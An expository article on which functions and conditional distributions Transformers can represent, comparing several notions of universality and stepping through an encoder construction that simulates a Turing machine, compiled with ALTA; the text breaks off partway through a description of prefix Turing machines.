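# Computational universality of Transformers: which conditional distributions they can represent

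## Turing machines, Transformers and conditional distributions

A Transformer is a kind of neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, and those vectors into predictions. Nearly all present-day language models are Transformers. A Turing machine is an abstract computer, much simpler than any real one, that can carry out every procedure computer scientists recognise as an algorithm. Work on the computational universality of Transformers examines whether, for every calculation a Turing machine can perform, there is a Transformer that can perform it too. The answer depends on details such as how large the network may grow, how precisely it stores numbers, and whether it may write out intermediate steps before it answers. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) surveyed this work in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* and found that seemingly contradictory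 results often rest on different assumptions about such details.

### Turing machines

Alan Turing described his machine in a 1936–7 paper. He needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure to prove that no such procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is derivable.

A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that hold one symbol each. A head reads and writes one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A table of rules, called the transition function $\delta$, determines each step. The rule $\delta(q, a) = (r, b, m)$ means that if the machine is in state $q$ and the head reads symbol $a$, the machine writes $b$ in place of $a$, moves the head one square left or right according to $m$, and enters state $r$. The machine halts when it enters a halting state.

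A Turing machine can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a task called parity, using two working states, *even* and *odd*. The machine starts in *even* at the left end of the string and moves right, switching state at every 1 and keeping its state at every 0. At the blank square after the string, it writes 1 if it is in *odd* and 0 if it is in *even*, then halts. On the string 1101, its states are *even, odd, even, even, odd*, so it writes 1.

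A Turing machine can compute parity using only its state, but other tasks need the tape. *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook example of a machine that accepts a row of 1s exactly when its length is a power of two. The head sweeps along the row, crossing off every second remaining 1, so each sweep halves the count. The machine rejects if a sweep finds an odd number of 1s greater than one, and accepts if it finds a single 1. Since the row can be any length, no fixed set of states could keep the count, so the machine has to leave marks and return to them. A Transformer has no tape, so to imitate such a machine it must keep track of the marks in some other way.

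A function is computable if some Turing machine, started on any input, halts after finitely many steps with the function's value on its tape. This means computable in principle, because the definition sets no limit on the number of steps or tape squares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Giving the machine several tapes, or a two-dimensional one, does not change the class of computable functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class contains everything any mechanical procedure could compute. Nobody can strictly prove it, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

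So far each task has its own machine. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, a single Turing machine that can run any other. The other machine's rules are written on its tape as ordinary symbols. In Turing's notation, a state is a D followed by as many As as the state's number, and a symbol is a D followed by as many Cs as the symbol's number, with a bare D for the blank. The rule "in state 2, on a blank, write symbol 1, move right, enter state 1" then becomes DAADDCRDA. One region of the universal machine's tape holds a list of such rules, and another holds a record of the imitated machine's tape, head position and state. At each step the universal machine finds the rule that matches the current state and symbol, then writes out the record that results from applying it. Its own transition function stays the same, however complicated the machine it imitates.

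Some Turing machines never halt. For example, a machine with only the two rules "write 0, move right, enter state 2" and "write 1, move right, enter state 1" keeps writing 0101… on a blank tape. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can determine whether a given machine halts on a given input. Suppose a machine H could do this. Then one could build a machine D that takes the description of any machine, uses H to determine whether that machine halts on its own description, and loops if it does or halts if it doesn't. D would halt on its own description exactly when it doesn't halt, so H cannot exist. A universal machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it halts, but running a program can't establish that it never halts. Whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and check.

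### Transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The Transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector for each token, the token embedding, and adds a second vector, the position embedding, that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. The position embedding is needed because the attention operation described below takes no account of order. The original model used vectors of 512 numbers and built its position embeddings from sines and cosines. Theoretical constructions often use simpler quantities, such as the position $i$, $i^2$ or $1/i$.

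The sum of the two embeddings is the starting value of the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position has its own vector, which passes through every layer in order. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless a layer in between cancels it, so the stream serves as the network's working memory.

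Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weights that training adjusts. The match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ gives a score, the scores give weights that sum to 1, and the output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

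$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The middle formula is the softmax. Actual layers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel; the original model had eight per layer.

Many proofs replace the softmax with hard attention, which splits the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. If $M_i$ is the set of positions with the top score for query $i$, then $\alpha_{ij} = 1/|M_i|$ for $j$ in $M_i$ and 0 for every other position. Chiang and colleagues give the example of three positions with scores 0, 1 and 1. The softmax weights are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the hard weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If the values at the three positions are 10, 2 and 4, softmax attention returns about 4.09, because the first position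 still has some weight, while hard attention returns exactly 3. Multiplying all the scores by ten reduces the softmax weight on the first position to about 0.00002, so the output is 3.0002.

Hard attention is useful in proofs because it can copy the contents of one position without mixing in anything from the others, but results about it may not carry over to ordinary Transformers. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) partly addresses this concern by proving that softmax attention can simulate this kind of hard attention if the scores can be scaled up, as in the example. However, according to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), a Transformer that learns to attend sharply must do so by increasing the magnitude of its weights, and training large Transformers with hard attention from the start tends to work badly.

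The other part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It acts on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere: $\text{MLP}(x) = \max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. Taking the maximum with zero lets it compute logical operations. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "and". Combinations of such units can reproduce any finite table, including a Turing machine's transition function. Standard layers also rescale their vectors (layer normalisation), but Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis for simplicity.

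The two main forms of Transformer are encoders and decoders. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, and the output comes after the last layer, so the number of rounds of computation equals the number of layers, whatever the input. In a decoder, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the network sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their softmax weights zero. A decoder produces text one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. Vaswani and colleagues combined an encoder with a decoder, whereas chatbots use only decoders.

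A decoder can work in stages because each token it generates becomes part of its input. Given 101 × 101, it may output 10201 at once, or first write out partial products and then the answer. These intermediate tokens are its chain of thought. Each one adds another pass through all the layers before the answer, and the tokens already written serve as memory that the network would not otherwise have.

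Precision, the number of bits that store each number inside the network, matters just as much. A number with $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold an entire tape, however long, by storing 1101 as the binary fraction 0.1101, for example. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a proof that Transformers are as powerful as Turing machines under this assumption, and warns that very subtle differences in the model can change what it can express. The assumption is easy to make by accident. For example, a construction that uses $i^2$ as a position embedding needs 20 bits to write that number exactly at position 1,000, and more at later positions.

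### Conditional distributions

A Transformer usually outputs a set of probabilities. Let $x$ be an input, such as a string of any finite length, and let $\mathcal{Y}$ be a finite set of labels. A conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ assigns each input $x$ a probability for every label $y$ in $\mathcal{Y}$, and these probabilities sum to 1. For an encoder that sorts film reviews, $x$ is the review and the labels might be "favourable" and "unfavourable". For a decoder, $x$ is the text so far and the labels are the tokens that could come next.

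The network does not compute the probabilities directly. Its last step turns a final vector into one score for each label, the logit $f(x)_y$, and the same softmax that appears in attention converts logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)_y}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{f(x)_{y'}}} .$$

Suppose the logits for a review are 2 for "favourable" and 0 for "unfavourable". Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the probabilities are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$. Logits of 5 and 3 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. The same calculation applies to a task with a definite answer, such as parity, where logits of 10 for the correct label and 0 for the other give the correct label a probability of about 0.99995.

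In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) assume that logits are rational numbers. This loses little realism, because networks calculate with finite precision, and it lets a Turing machine write each logit down exactly. A Turing machine can then compute, in the ordinary sense, the function $f$ from inputs to logits, which they call a model function.

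Training may not find weights that compute a function, even when such weights exist. Shaw and colleagues tested this with parity. They trained Transformers from random starting weights, once with the usual objective of predicting the training labels and once with an objective that also penalises complicated weights. Both networks got every training string right, but on longer strings they scored 56.4% and 60.4%, where guessing would get about half. Shaw and colleagues also started a network from weights they had worked out by hand with the help of ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into Transformer weights. That network scored 100% on the longer strings, so the trained networks did not fail for lack of capacity. Parity is notoriously difficult, and other tasks may be easier to learn. Below, a Transformer can *represent* a function if some weights compute it, and a function is *learnable*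 if a stated training procedure finds such weights from data.

Universality is first of all a question of which functions from $x$ to $p(y \mid x)$ a Transformer can represent with some choice of weights, and how large the network must be. For encoders with a finite label set, Shaw and colleagues proved that such weights exist for every computable function with rational logits, given enough layers and a long enough context. The number of layers and the context length needed depend on how long the corresponding Turing machine runs and how much tape it uses.

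## What it means to call a Transformer universal

Researchers call Transformers universal in four senses, which differ mainly in the order of the phrases "for every" and "there is". "For every lock there is a key that opens it" allows each lock to have its own key, while "there is a key that opens every lock" requires a single master key. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", and anything introduced later in a formula may depend on what was introduced before it. A convenient test case is deciding whether a binary string is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, as 0110 does and 0111 does not.

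### Universal approximation

A class of networks is a universal approximator if, for any continuous function, some network in the class comes as close to it as one likes. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved this for Transformers with trainable position embeddings. Let $f$ be a continuous function that turns $n$ input vectors into $n$ output vectors, on a closed and bounded region. Then

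$$\forall n\ \ \forall f\ \ \forall \varepsilon > 0\ \ \exists T:\quad \Big(\int \lVert f(X) - T(X)\rVert_p^p \, dX\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon .$$

The network $T$ may depend on the length, the function and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The proof cuts the region into small cubes of side $\delta$ and treats $f$ as constant on each. A stack of attention layers assigns each token a number that depends on the whole input, so "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". The MLPs then turn each number into the required output. Two heads and four hidden units per layer suffice for every $n$, but the depth grows quickly. For input vectors with $d$ entries, the attention stack has $\delta^{-d} + 1$ layers. With $\delta = 0.01$, that is 101 layers for $d = 1$ and more than a million for $d = 3$.

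To apply this to palindromes of length 4, one needs a continuous function that gives the right answer on binary strings, such as

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = (1 - |x_1 - x_4|)(1 - |x_2 - x_3|),$$

which is 1 on 0110 and 0 on 0111. However, the integral measures average error over the whole region, and the sixteen binary strings are isolated points with no volume. A network could meet the bound and still be wrong on all sixteen. Later results close this gap by bounding the largest error anywhere in the region, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025). If that error is below one half, rounding the output gives the right answer for every string of length 4. It gives no answer for length 5, where the network does not even have a position embedding for the last symbol.

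Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, showed that two layers of attention suffice for universal approximation without any MLP. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces this to a single head in a single layer, plus linear maps. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, removed the restriction to a fixed length $n$, so one set of weights approximates the target at every $n$. Their result requires the inputs to be samples of a smooth enough curve, so that neighbouring vectors get closer together as $n$ grows. The vectors for 0 and 1 stay a fixed distance apart, so beyond some length the only binary strings that qualify are 00…0 and 11…1.

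### Turing-completeness

Turing-completeness concerns strings of every length, and it asks for exact answers:

$$\forall M\ \ \exists T\ \ \forall x:\quad T(x) = M(x),$$

where $M$ is a Turing machine and $x$ is any input on which it halts. Here the network may depend on the machine but not on the input, so one network has to serve all lengths. Yun and colleagues point out that neither this property nor universal approximation implies the other.

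A Turing machine can recognise palindromes by comparing the first and last symbols, erasing both and repeating, which takes about $n^2/2$ steps. For this task one can also build a network by hand, as an encoder with two layers of hard attention. Suppose the position embedding supplies $i$, $i^2$, $n$ and $1/n$. In the first layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$2(n+1-i)\,j - j^2 = (n+1-i)^2 - \big(j - (n+1-i)\big)^2 ,$$

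which is highest at the mirror position $j = n+1-i$. Attention therefore copies the mirror symbol to position $i$, and the MLP computes 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 if they match. The second layer averages these results over all positions. The average is 0 for a palindrome and at least $2/n$ for anything else, so the sign of the average minus $1/n$ gives the answer. For 0111, positions 1 and 4 disagree with their mirrors, the average is 1/2, and $1/2 - 1/4$ is positive. The weights are the same for every $n$, although $i^2$ needs more bits in longer strings.

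Turing-completeness requires that for every Turing machine there be a network that simulates it, including machines that run for more steps than any fixed number of layers could carry out. The usual proofs therefore use decoders that write out intermediate steps.

Many theorems that go by this name have a weaker order of quantifiers:

$$\forall M\ \ \forall n\ \ \exists T\ \ \forall x \text{ with } |x| \le n:\quad T(x) = M(x).$$

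*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most published results are of this kind and use a family of networks, one per length limit, whereas people in practice use a single network. On its own, the weaker statement is almost trivial. For example, there are only 2,097,151 binary strings of length 20 or less, and a large enough network could store the answer to each in a table. Such theorems are informative because they show how slowly the network can grow as the length limit increases. The encoder theorem by Shaw and colleagues also lets the network grow.

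### One network, with the program in the prompt

The Transformer counterpart of a universal Turing machine is a single network $U$ that computes any computable function $\varphi$ when a suitable prompt $\pi$ stands before the input:

$$\exists U\ \ \forall \varphi\ \ \exists \pi\ \ \forall x:\quad U(\pi x) = \varphi(x).$$

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved this for decoders with hard attention. They note that the existence of such a network follows from earlier work, because if there is a Transformer for every Turing machine, there is one for a universal machine. The network obtained that way is cumbersome, so they built one directly.

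The prompts are programs for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. An instruction writes a bit, moves a head one cell, halts, or jumps to another instruction depending on the bit under a head. Programs can be arbitrarily long but the vocabulary has only 23 tokens, so there cannot be a separate token for each jump destination. Instead, the distance is written out, with three plus signs for a jump three instructions ahead. Each input symbol is written as two bits (10 for 0 and 11 for 1), which leaves 00 to mark blank cells.

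The prompt for palindromes would contain a program that copies the input from tape A to tape B, returns A's head to the start, and then compares symbols while A's head moves right and B's moves left. The network executes the program by writing each step into its chain of thought, which then holds the whole history of moves and writes. A head's position is the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, and a cell's current content is what the program last wrote there.

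Attention returns averages, so getting a head position from it takes a trick. If $S$ is the sum of the moves (+1 for right, −1 for left) over the first $i+1$ tokens, attention can supply $S/(i+1)$ and $1/(i+1)$. Layer normalisation rescales this pair to length 1, and the unwanted factor disappears:

$$\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+1}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{S^2+1}}\right).$$

Two steps with the head in the same place now have identical vectors, so attention can match them. A two-tape program that runs for $t$ steps uses a number of tokens proportional to $t$, so for palindromes the chain of thought grows only linearly with the length of the string.

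The prompt is the same for every input, and because it is finite, it cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs. The network is also finite, so it cannot have memorised all computable functions. Qiu and colleagues do assume exact arithmetic, with a number of bits that grows as the logarithm of the input length plus the running time.

### One Transformer that imitates others

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, use "universal" for something else. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of all Transformers with $H$ heads per layer, $L$ layers, input vectors of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers and heads of size $d$. A universal Transformer for $\mathcal{C}$ has fixed internal weights and matches any member of the class once it gets the right embedding matrix $E$:

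$$\exists U\ \ \forall T \in \mathcal{C}\ \ \exists E\ \ \forall X:\quad U(XE) = T(X).$$

The embedding matrix acts as the program, and $X$ can have any length. (Dehghani and colleagues had already given the name Universal Transformer to a recurrent variant of the architecture, which is unrelated.)

The construction starts with networks made of attention alone. The output of such a network is a sum over paths, where a path picks one head in each layer, so there are $H^L$ paths. The matrix $E$ has a separate block for each path and stores there the product of the target's weights along it. The fixed weights of $U$ are 0s and 1s that switch blocks on and off, and they make every attention pattern in $U$ equal to the one in the target. With two or more heads, the vectors inside $U$ need

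$$m = \frac{2H(H^L - 1)}{H-1}\, d + H^L d_{\text{in}}$$

entries. That comes to 1,024 for two layers of four heads with $d = 24$ and $d_{\text{in}} = 4$. For six layers of eight heads, with $d = 64$ and $d_{\text{in}} = 512$ as in the original Transformer's encoder, it comes to about 173 million. Liu and colleagues also proved that any construction that copies the attention patterns needs at least $H^{L/2}$ entries, so exponential growth with depth is unavoidable on this route. A network of the same size with random weights is universal too, with probability 1.

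Residual connections and gated MLPs fit into the construction, but standard layer normalisation does not. If $X$ is zero, then $XE$ is also zero, so $U$ gives the same output for every $E$, whereas a target network can add any bias it has learned.

If some member of $\mathcal{C}$ decides palindromes, this kind of universality guarantees that $U$ decides them with the right embedding. The theorem does not help if no member does. The two-layer palindrome network above uses hard attention and MLPs, so it is not in the attention-only class. The paper's closest experiment is on balanced parentheses in strings of up to 60 symbols. With the internal weights frozen, the 0/1 construction reached 100% accuracy and a random network 94.4%. The experiment went slightly beyond the theorem, because training adjusted the output matrix as well as the embedding.

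Running every program is a stronger ability than imitating every Transformer of one size, because each member of $\mathcal{C}$ stops after $L$ layers even if a computation needs more steps. A program can evaluate any Transformer whose weights have finite descriptions, so a network that runs every program can also imitate these Transformers, though Liu and colleagues note that this route does not guarantee efficiency. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier construction that is closer to the prompted network, because the target's weights are part of the input. Its encoder takes the weight matrices of a single-layer Transformer and an input to that Transformer, and returns the Transformer's output, for one input length and one set of matrix sizes.

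### Why the ingredients need limits

All these definitions use the term "Transformer", and the theorems become too strong if it is defined too broadly. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) allows the MLP to be any size-preserving function, meaning that its output has at most a constant factor more bits than its input. Every function computable in linear time meets this condition. The paper also uses what it calls saturated attention, which splits its weight equally among the top-scoring positions. With this attention, rational numbers and any size-preserving MLP, a single layer can recognise any set of binary strings, including uncomputable ones.

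The trick is to pack the whole string into one fraction. A 1 at position $i$ becomes $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime number, and a 0 becomes 0. A head that attends equally to all positions then averages these fractions. A second coordinate, equal to 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, averages to $1/n$, which supplies the length and turns the average back into a sum. For 0110 the sum is

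$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{8}{15}.$$

The denominator is $3 \times 5$, the product of the second and third primes, so the 1s are at positions 2 and 3. The "MLP" factorises the denominator, recovers the string and applies any yes-or-no function $g$ to it. For palindromes, $g$ is easy to compute. But $g$ could also be the function that returns 1 when the string describes a Turing machine that halts. This $g$ outputs one bit, so it is size-preserving, and the network solves the halting problem because it is defined to include $g$.

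A standard MLP with $k$ hidden units cannot compute every $g$ from a single number unless $k$ is close to $2^n$. Its output is a line with at most $k$ bends, so it can switch between yes and no at most $k+1$ times, while an arbitrary $g$ may have to switch nearly $2^n$ times. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar limit for Transformers with many layers, softmax attention and unlimited precision. The VC dimension of an architecture is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way as its weights vary. For a standard Transformer of fixed size, it is at most a constant times $n^4$, but computing every function of $n$ bits requires a VC dimension of $2^n$. At $n = 30$, $2^n$ is over a billion and $n^4$ is 810,000.

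Merrill and colleagues regard their construction as unrealistic, and they rule it out by restricting the numbers the network can use. If every denominator is a power of two, as in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, each vector holds only about $\log n$ bits and cannot contain the whole string. The network can then recognise only languages in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can decide with "and", "or" and threshold gates.

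A Transformer with a standard MLP can still represent some uncomputable functions, because a single weight can hold infinite information. Dooley and colleagues use Chaitin's constant $\Omega$, the probability that a universal prefix Turing machine halts when its program comes from coin tosses. (A prefix machine reads its program from a separate one-way tape, so no halting program is the beginning of another.) Their one-layer network uses uniform attention to compute the fraction of 1s in the string, and its MLP computes $\max(0, \Omega - \text{fraction})$. The network accepts if the result is positive, so it recognises the strings in which the fraction of 1s is below $\Omega$.

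No Turing machine can do the same. If one could, its answer on 01 would reveal whether $\Omega$ is above 1/2, its answer on 0111 would reveal whether $\Omega$ is above 3/4, and further answers would give any number of binary digits of $\Omega$. The first $N$ digits are enough to decide which programs of up to $N$ bits halt. We can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\text{length}}$ for each one that halts, until the total reaches the number given by those digits. Any program of up to $N$ bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above $\Omega$.

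Rational weights rule this out, because a fraction has a finite description. With 0.7 in place of $\Omega$, the same network checks whether fewer than 70% of the symbols are 1s, which a Turing machine can do by counting. The position embedding needs a similar restriction. For strings that consist only of 1s, Dooley and colleagues put the answer for length $i$ into the embedding of position $i$, and attention at the last position reads it. If the answers are uncomputable, so is the embedding. With rational weights, a standard MLP and a computable position embedding, a Turing machine can compute the network layer by layer. Hard attention needs only exact arithmetic on fractions, and softmax scores can be calculated to any accuracy.

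When the network may change with the length of the input, a further restriction is that one algorithm must produce the weights of the whole family. Otherwise, each network could have the answer for the string of 1s of its length built in as a single bit, and each would still be an ordinary network. Circuit theory has the same problem, and Merrill and colleagues describe the usual remedy, called uniformity, which requires a single Turing machine that can write out the circuit for length $n$ when given $n$.

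## How a Transformer encoder runs a Turing machine

Shaw and colleagues proved their theorem by building the encoder. Each input position represents one square of a Turing machine's tape, and each layer carries out one step of the machine. Positions can represent squares because each has its own vector in the residual stream, and every layer can change part of that vector. The simplest version has a single tape.

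### One tape

The encoder's input is the initial contents of the tape, between a START token and an END token. Each position holds five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *symbol* | the symbol on this square | the input token |
| *head* | 1 if the tape head is on this square, otherwise 0 | 1 at START, 0 elsewhere |
| *state* | the machine's current state | the initial state |
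| *halted* | 1 if the machine has halted, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| *one* | always 1 | 1 |

Only the symbol and the head flag differ between positions. Every position keeps a copy of the state because the MLP works on each position separately and can use only what that position's vector contains.

A layer begins with three attention heads. The first gives every position a copy of the symbol under the tape head. Its query is *one*, its key is the tape-head flag and its value is the symbol, so the only position that matches is the one whose flag is 1. The second copies the flag of the position one place to the left, and the third copies the flag of the position one place to the right. The scores of these two depend only on the signed distance between positions, through a bias that directs attention to the immediate neighbour.

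Each position now has the state $q$ and the symbol $a$ under the tape head, which is all that the transition function $\delta(q, a) = (r, b, m)$ needs. The MLP then updates every position as follows:

- If *halted* is 1, nothing changes.
- Otherwise the state becomes $r$, and *halted* becomes 1 if the rule ends the computation.
- If this position has the tape head, its symbol becomes $b$, and its flag becomes 0 if the tape head moves.
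- If $m$ is "right" and the left neighbour had the tape head, this position's flag becomes 1. The same happens if $m$ is "left" and the right neighbour had it.

Every position computes the same transition, but only one rewrites its symbol and only one becomes the tape head's new location. This construction requires an encoder because the third attention head attends to a later position, which a decoder's attention cannot do.

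START has no left neighbour and END has no right neighbour, so at each of these positions one of the neighbour heads has nothing to select and its output is undefined. The last update rule therefore prevents START from receiving the tape head on a right move and END from receiving it on a left move. If the tape head moves right from END, no position receives it and the simulation fails, so the number of positions limits how much tape the machine can use.

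### A parity machine on 1011

The two-state parity machine from the first section needs only small changes to run on this encoder. It starts on START, which it skips, and writes its answer on END instead of on a blank square. For the input 1011, the encoder has six positions, numbered 0 to 5.

| After layer | Symbol read | State | Tape head at | Tape | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | none | *even* | 0 | START 1 0 1 1 END | 0 |
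| 1 | START | *even* | 1 | START 1 0 1 1 END | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | *odd* | 2 | START 1 0 1 1 END | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | *odd* | 3 | START 1 0 1 1 END | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | *even* | 4 | START 1 0 1 1 END | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | *odd* | 5 | START 1 0 1 1 END | 0 |
| 6 | END | *odd* | 5 | START 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

When layer 4 begins, the machine is in state *odd* and the tape head is at position 3, on a 1. The first attention head copies this 1 to all six positions. The second attention head sends a 1 only to position 4, whose left neighbour has the tape head, and the third sends a 1 only to position 2, whose right neighbour has it. The rule for *odd* and 1 is "enter *even*, move right", so the MLP changes the state to *even* at every position, sets the flag at position 3 to 0 and sets the flag at position 4 to 1. The flag at position 2 would become 1 only if the rule moved the tape head left.

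The parity machine never moves left, and it writes only at the end. A machine that crosses off symbols, like the one that recognises powers of two, also moves left and writes earlier in the run. If the rule in layer 4 had been "write x, move left", the symbol at position 3 would have changed to x and the tape head would have moved to position 2.

After layer 6, *halted* is 1 and further layers change nothing. A 42-layer encoder with the same weights in every layer gives the same answer as a 6-layer one.

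### From program to weights: ALTA

To get weights that carry out this computation, Shaw and colleagues wrote the description of the layers as a short program and compiled it. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the programming language, whose name stands for "A Language for Transformer Analysis", and its compiler. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and a function for the MLP. An interpreter can run the program symbolically, which helps with debugging, and the compiler turns it into weights. ALTA builds on RASP, an earlier language for describing Transformer computations, and on Tracr, a compiler for RASP programs. Unlike them, it can express loops without having the network write out intermediate tokens, because the Transformer reuses the same weights in every layer.

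The compiler stores each variable in the residual stream as a one-hot encoding, in which every possible value has its own entry. That entry is 1 when the variable has the value and 0 otherwise. In the parity example, the state takes two entries, (1, 0) for *even* and (0, 1) for *odd*, and the symbol takes four, for 0, 1, START and END. The five variables take 12 entries, and the outputs of the three attention heads take another eight.

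In the attention head that reads the tape, the query matrix selects the entry for *one* = 1 and the key matrix selects the entry for *head* = 1. With the default scale factor of 100, the score is 100 at the tape head and 0 at every other position, so the softmax gives the tape head a weight of almost exactly 1. The value matrix copies the four symbol entries, and the output matrix places them in the four entries reserved for the symbol read.

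The compiler turns the MLP function into a list of rules, each with its own hidden unit. One rule of the parity machine is "if the machine has not halted, the state is *odd* and the symbol read is 1, the state becomes *even*". Its hidden unit computes

$$h = \text{clip}\big(z_{\text{halted}=0} + z_{\text{state}=\text{odd}} + z_{\text{read}=1} - 2\big), \qquad \text{clip}(v) = \max(0, \min(1, v)).$$

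If all three conditions hold, the sum is 3 and $h = 1$. If fewer hold, the sum is at most 2 and the clipping gives $h = 0$. A rule with $N$ conditions has the bias $1 - N$. The unit's output weights are −1 on the entry for *odd* and +1 on the entry for *even*. The residual connection adds this output to the existing entries, so (0, 1) becomes (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0), which is the code for *even*. Further rules erase the three attention outputs, so that their entries are empty when the next layer's attention heads write to them. An ordinary MLP with ReLU units can do the clipping, since $\text{clip}(v) = \max(0, v) - \max(0, v - 1)$.

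Rules can only test whether a variable equals a value. A condition such as "the symbol is not START" therefore becomes several rules, one for each of the other symbols. The number of hidden units depends on the machine's transition function, but not on the length of the tape.

Listing rules takes far fewer hidden units than tabulating every combination of variable values, as Tracr does for functions of several variables. The 2024 paper has a program for SCAN, a benchmark that requires translating a command such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

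An ALTA program can also compute without imitating a Turing machine. ALTA's own parity program, for example, has no tape head. Every position holds a running parity and a "done" flag. START is done from the beginning, and each other position updates its parity as soon as its left neighbour is done. The program uses seven rules and two attention heads, and it takes four layers on 1011, where the imitated machine takes six. A right-to-left version of this program supplied the hand-derived weights in the parity training experiment. Imitating a Turing machine is often a poor way to use a Transformer, since only one square changes per layer, but it works for every algorithm.

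### A tape that grows

The encoder above has a fixed number of tape squares. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) removes this limit with a looped Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly and adds a blank position at the right end after each pass. After $t$ steps the tape head has moved at most $t$ squares and the context has grown by $t$ positions, so the head never runs off the end. The number of passes is not fixed in advance either. One set of weights therefore imitates a given machine on inputs of every length, however long it runs, which is Turing-completeness in the strict sense.

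Musat's network also differs in storing the state only at the tape head's position, so the state moves along the tape with the tape head. At each position, one attention head copies in the left neighbour's symbol and state, a second copies in the right neighbour's, and a third copies in those at the tape head's position. For each state-symbol pair, the MLP has four hidden units, which detect the pair at the position itself, at its left neighbour, at its right neighbour and at the tape head's position.

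In the step where the parity machine reads 1 in *odd* and moves right, the unit for "left neighbour has *odd* and 1" becomes active at the next square. It places the head flag and the state *even* there, and other units erase the head flag and *odd* from the old square. The unit for "right neighbour has *odd* and 1" becomes active one square to the left of the old square, but it has no outgoing weights, because this rule does not move left. The fourth unit passes any output to the first position, where the network emits it. Two states and four symbols (0, 1, a blank and a marker for the left end) give eight pairs, and with four units per pair there are 32 units. All the weights in the construction are −1, 0 or 1.

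### Prefix Turing machines

Musat's simulator and the single-tape encoder both have a particular machine built into their weights. Shaw and colleagues wanted one set of attention and MLP weights that could run any program, with the program stored separately. They therefore imitated a universal prefix Turing machine, which has four kinds of tape:

- The program tape holds 0s and 1s and has no blanks. The machine can only read it, and only from left to right.
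- The input tape holds the input $x$, and the machine can only read it.
- The work tape starts out blank. The machine can read it, write on it and move along it in both directions.
- The output tapes are for writing only. There is one for each label, and the machine writes the label's logit on it as a fraction.

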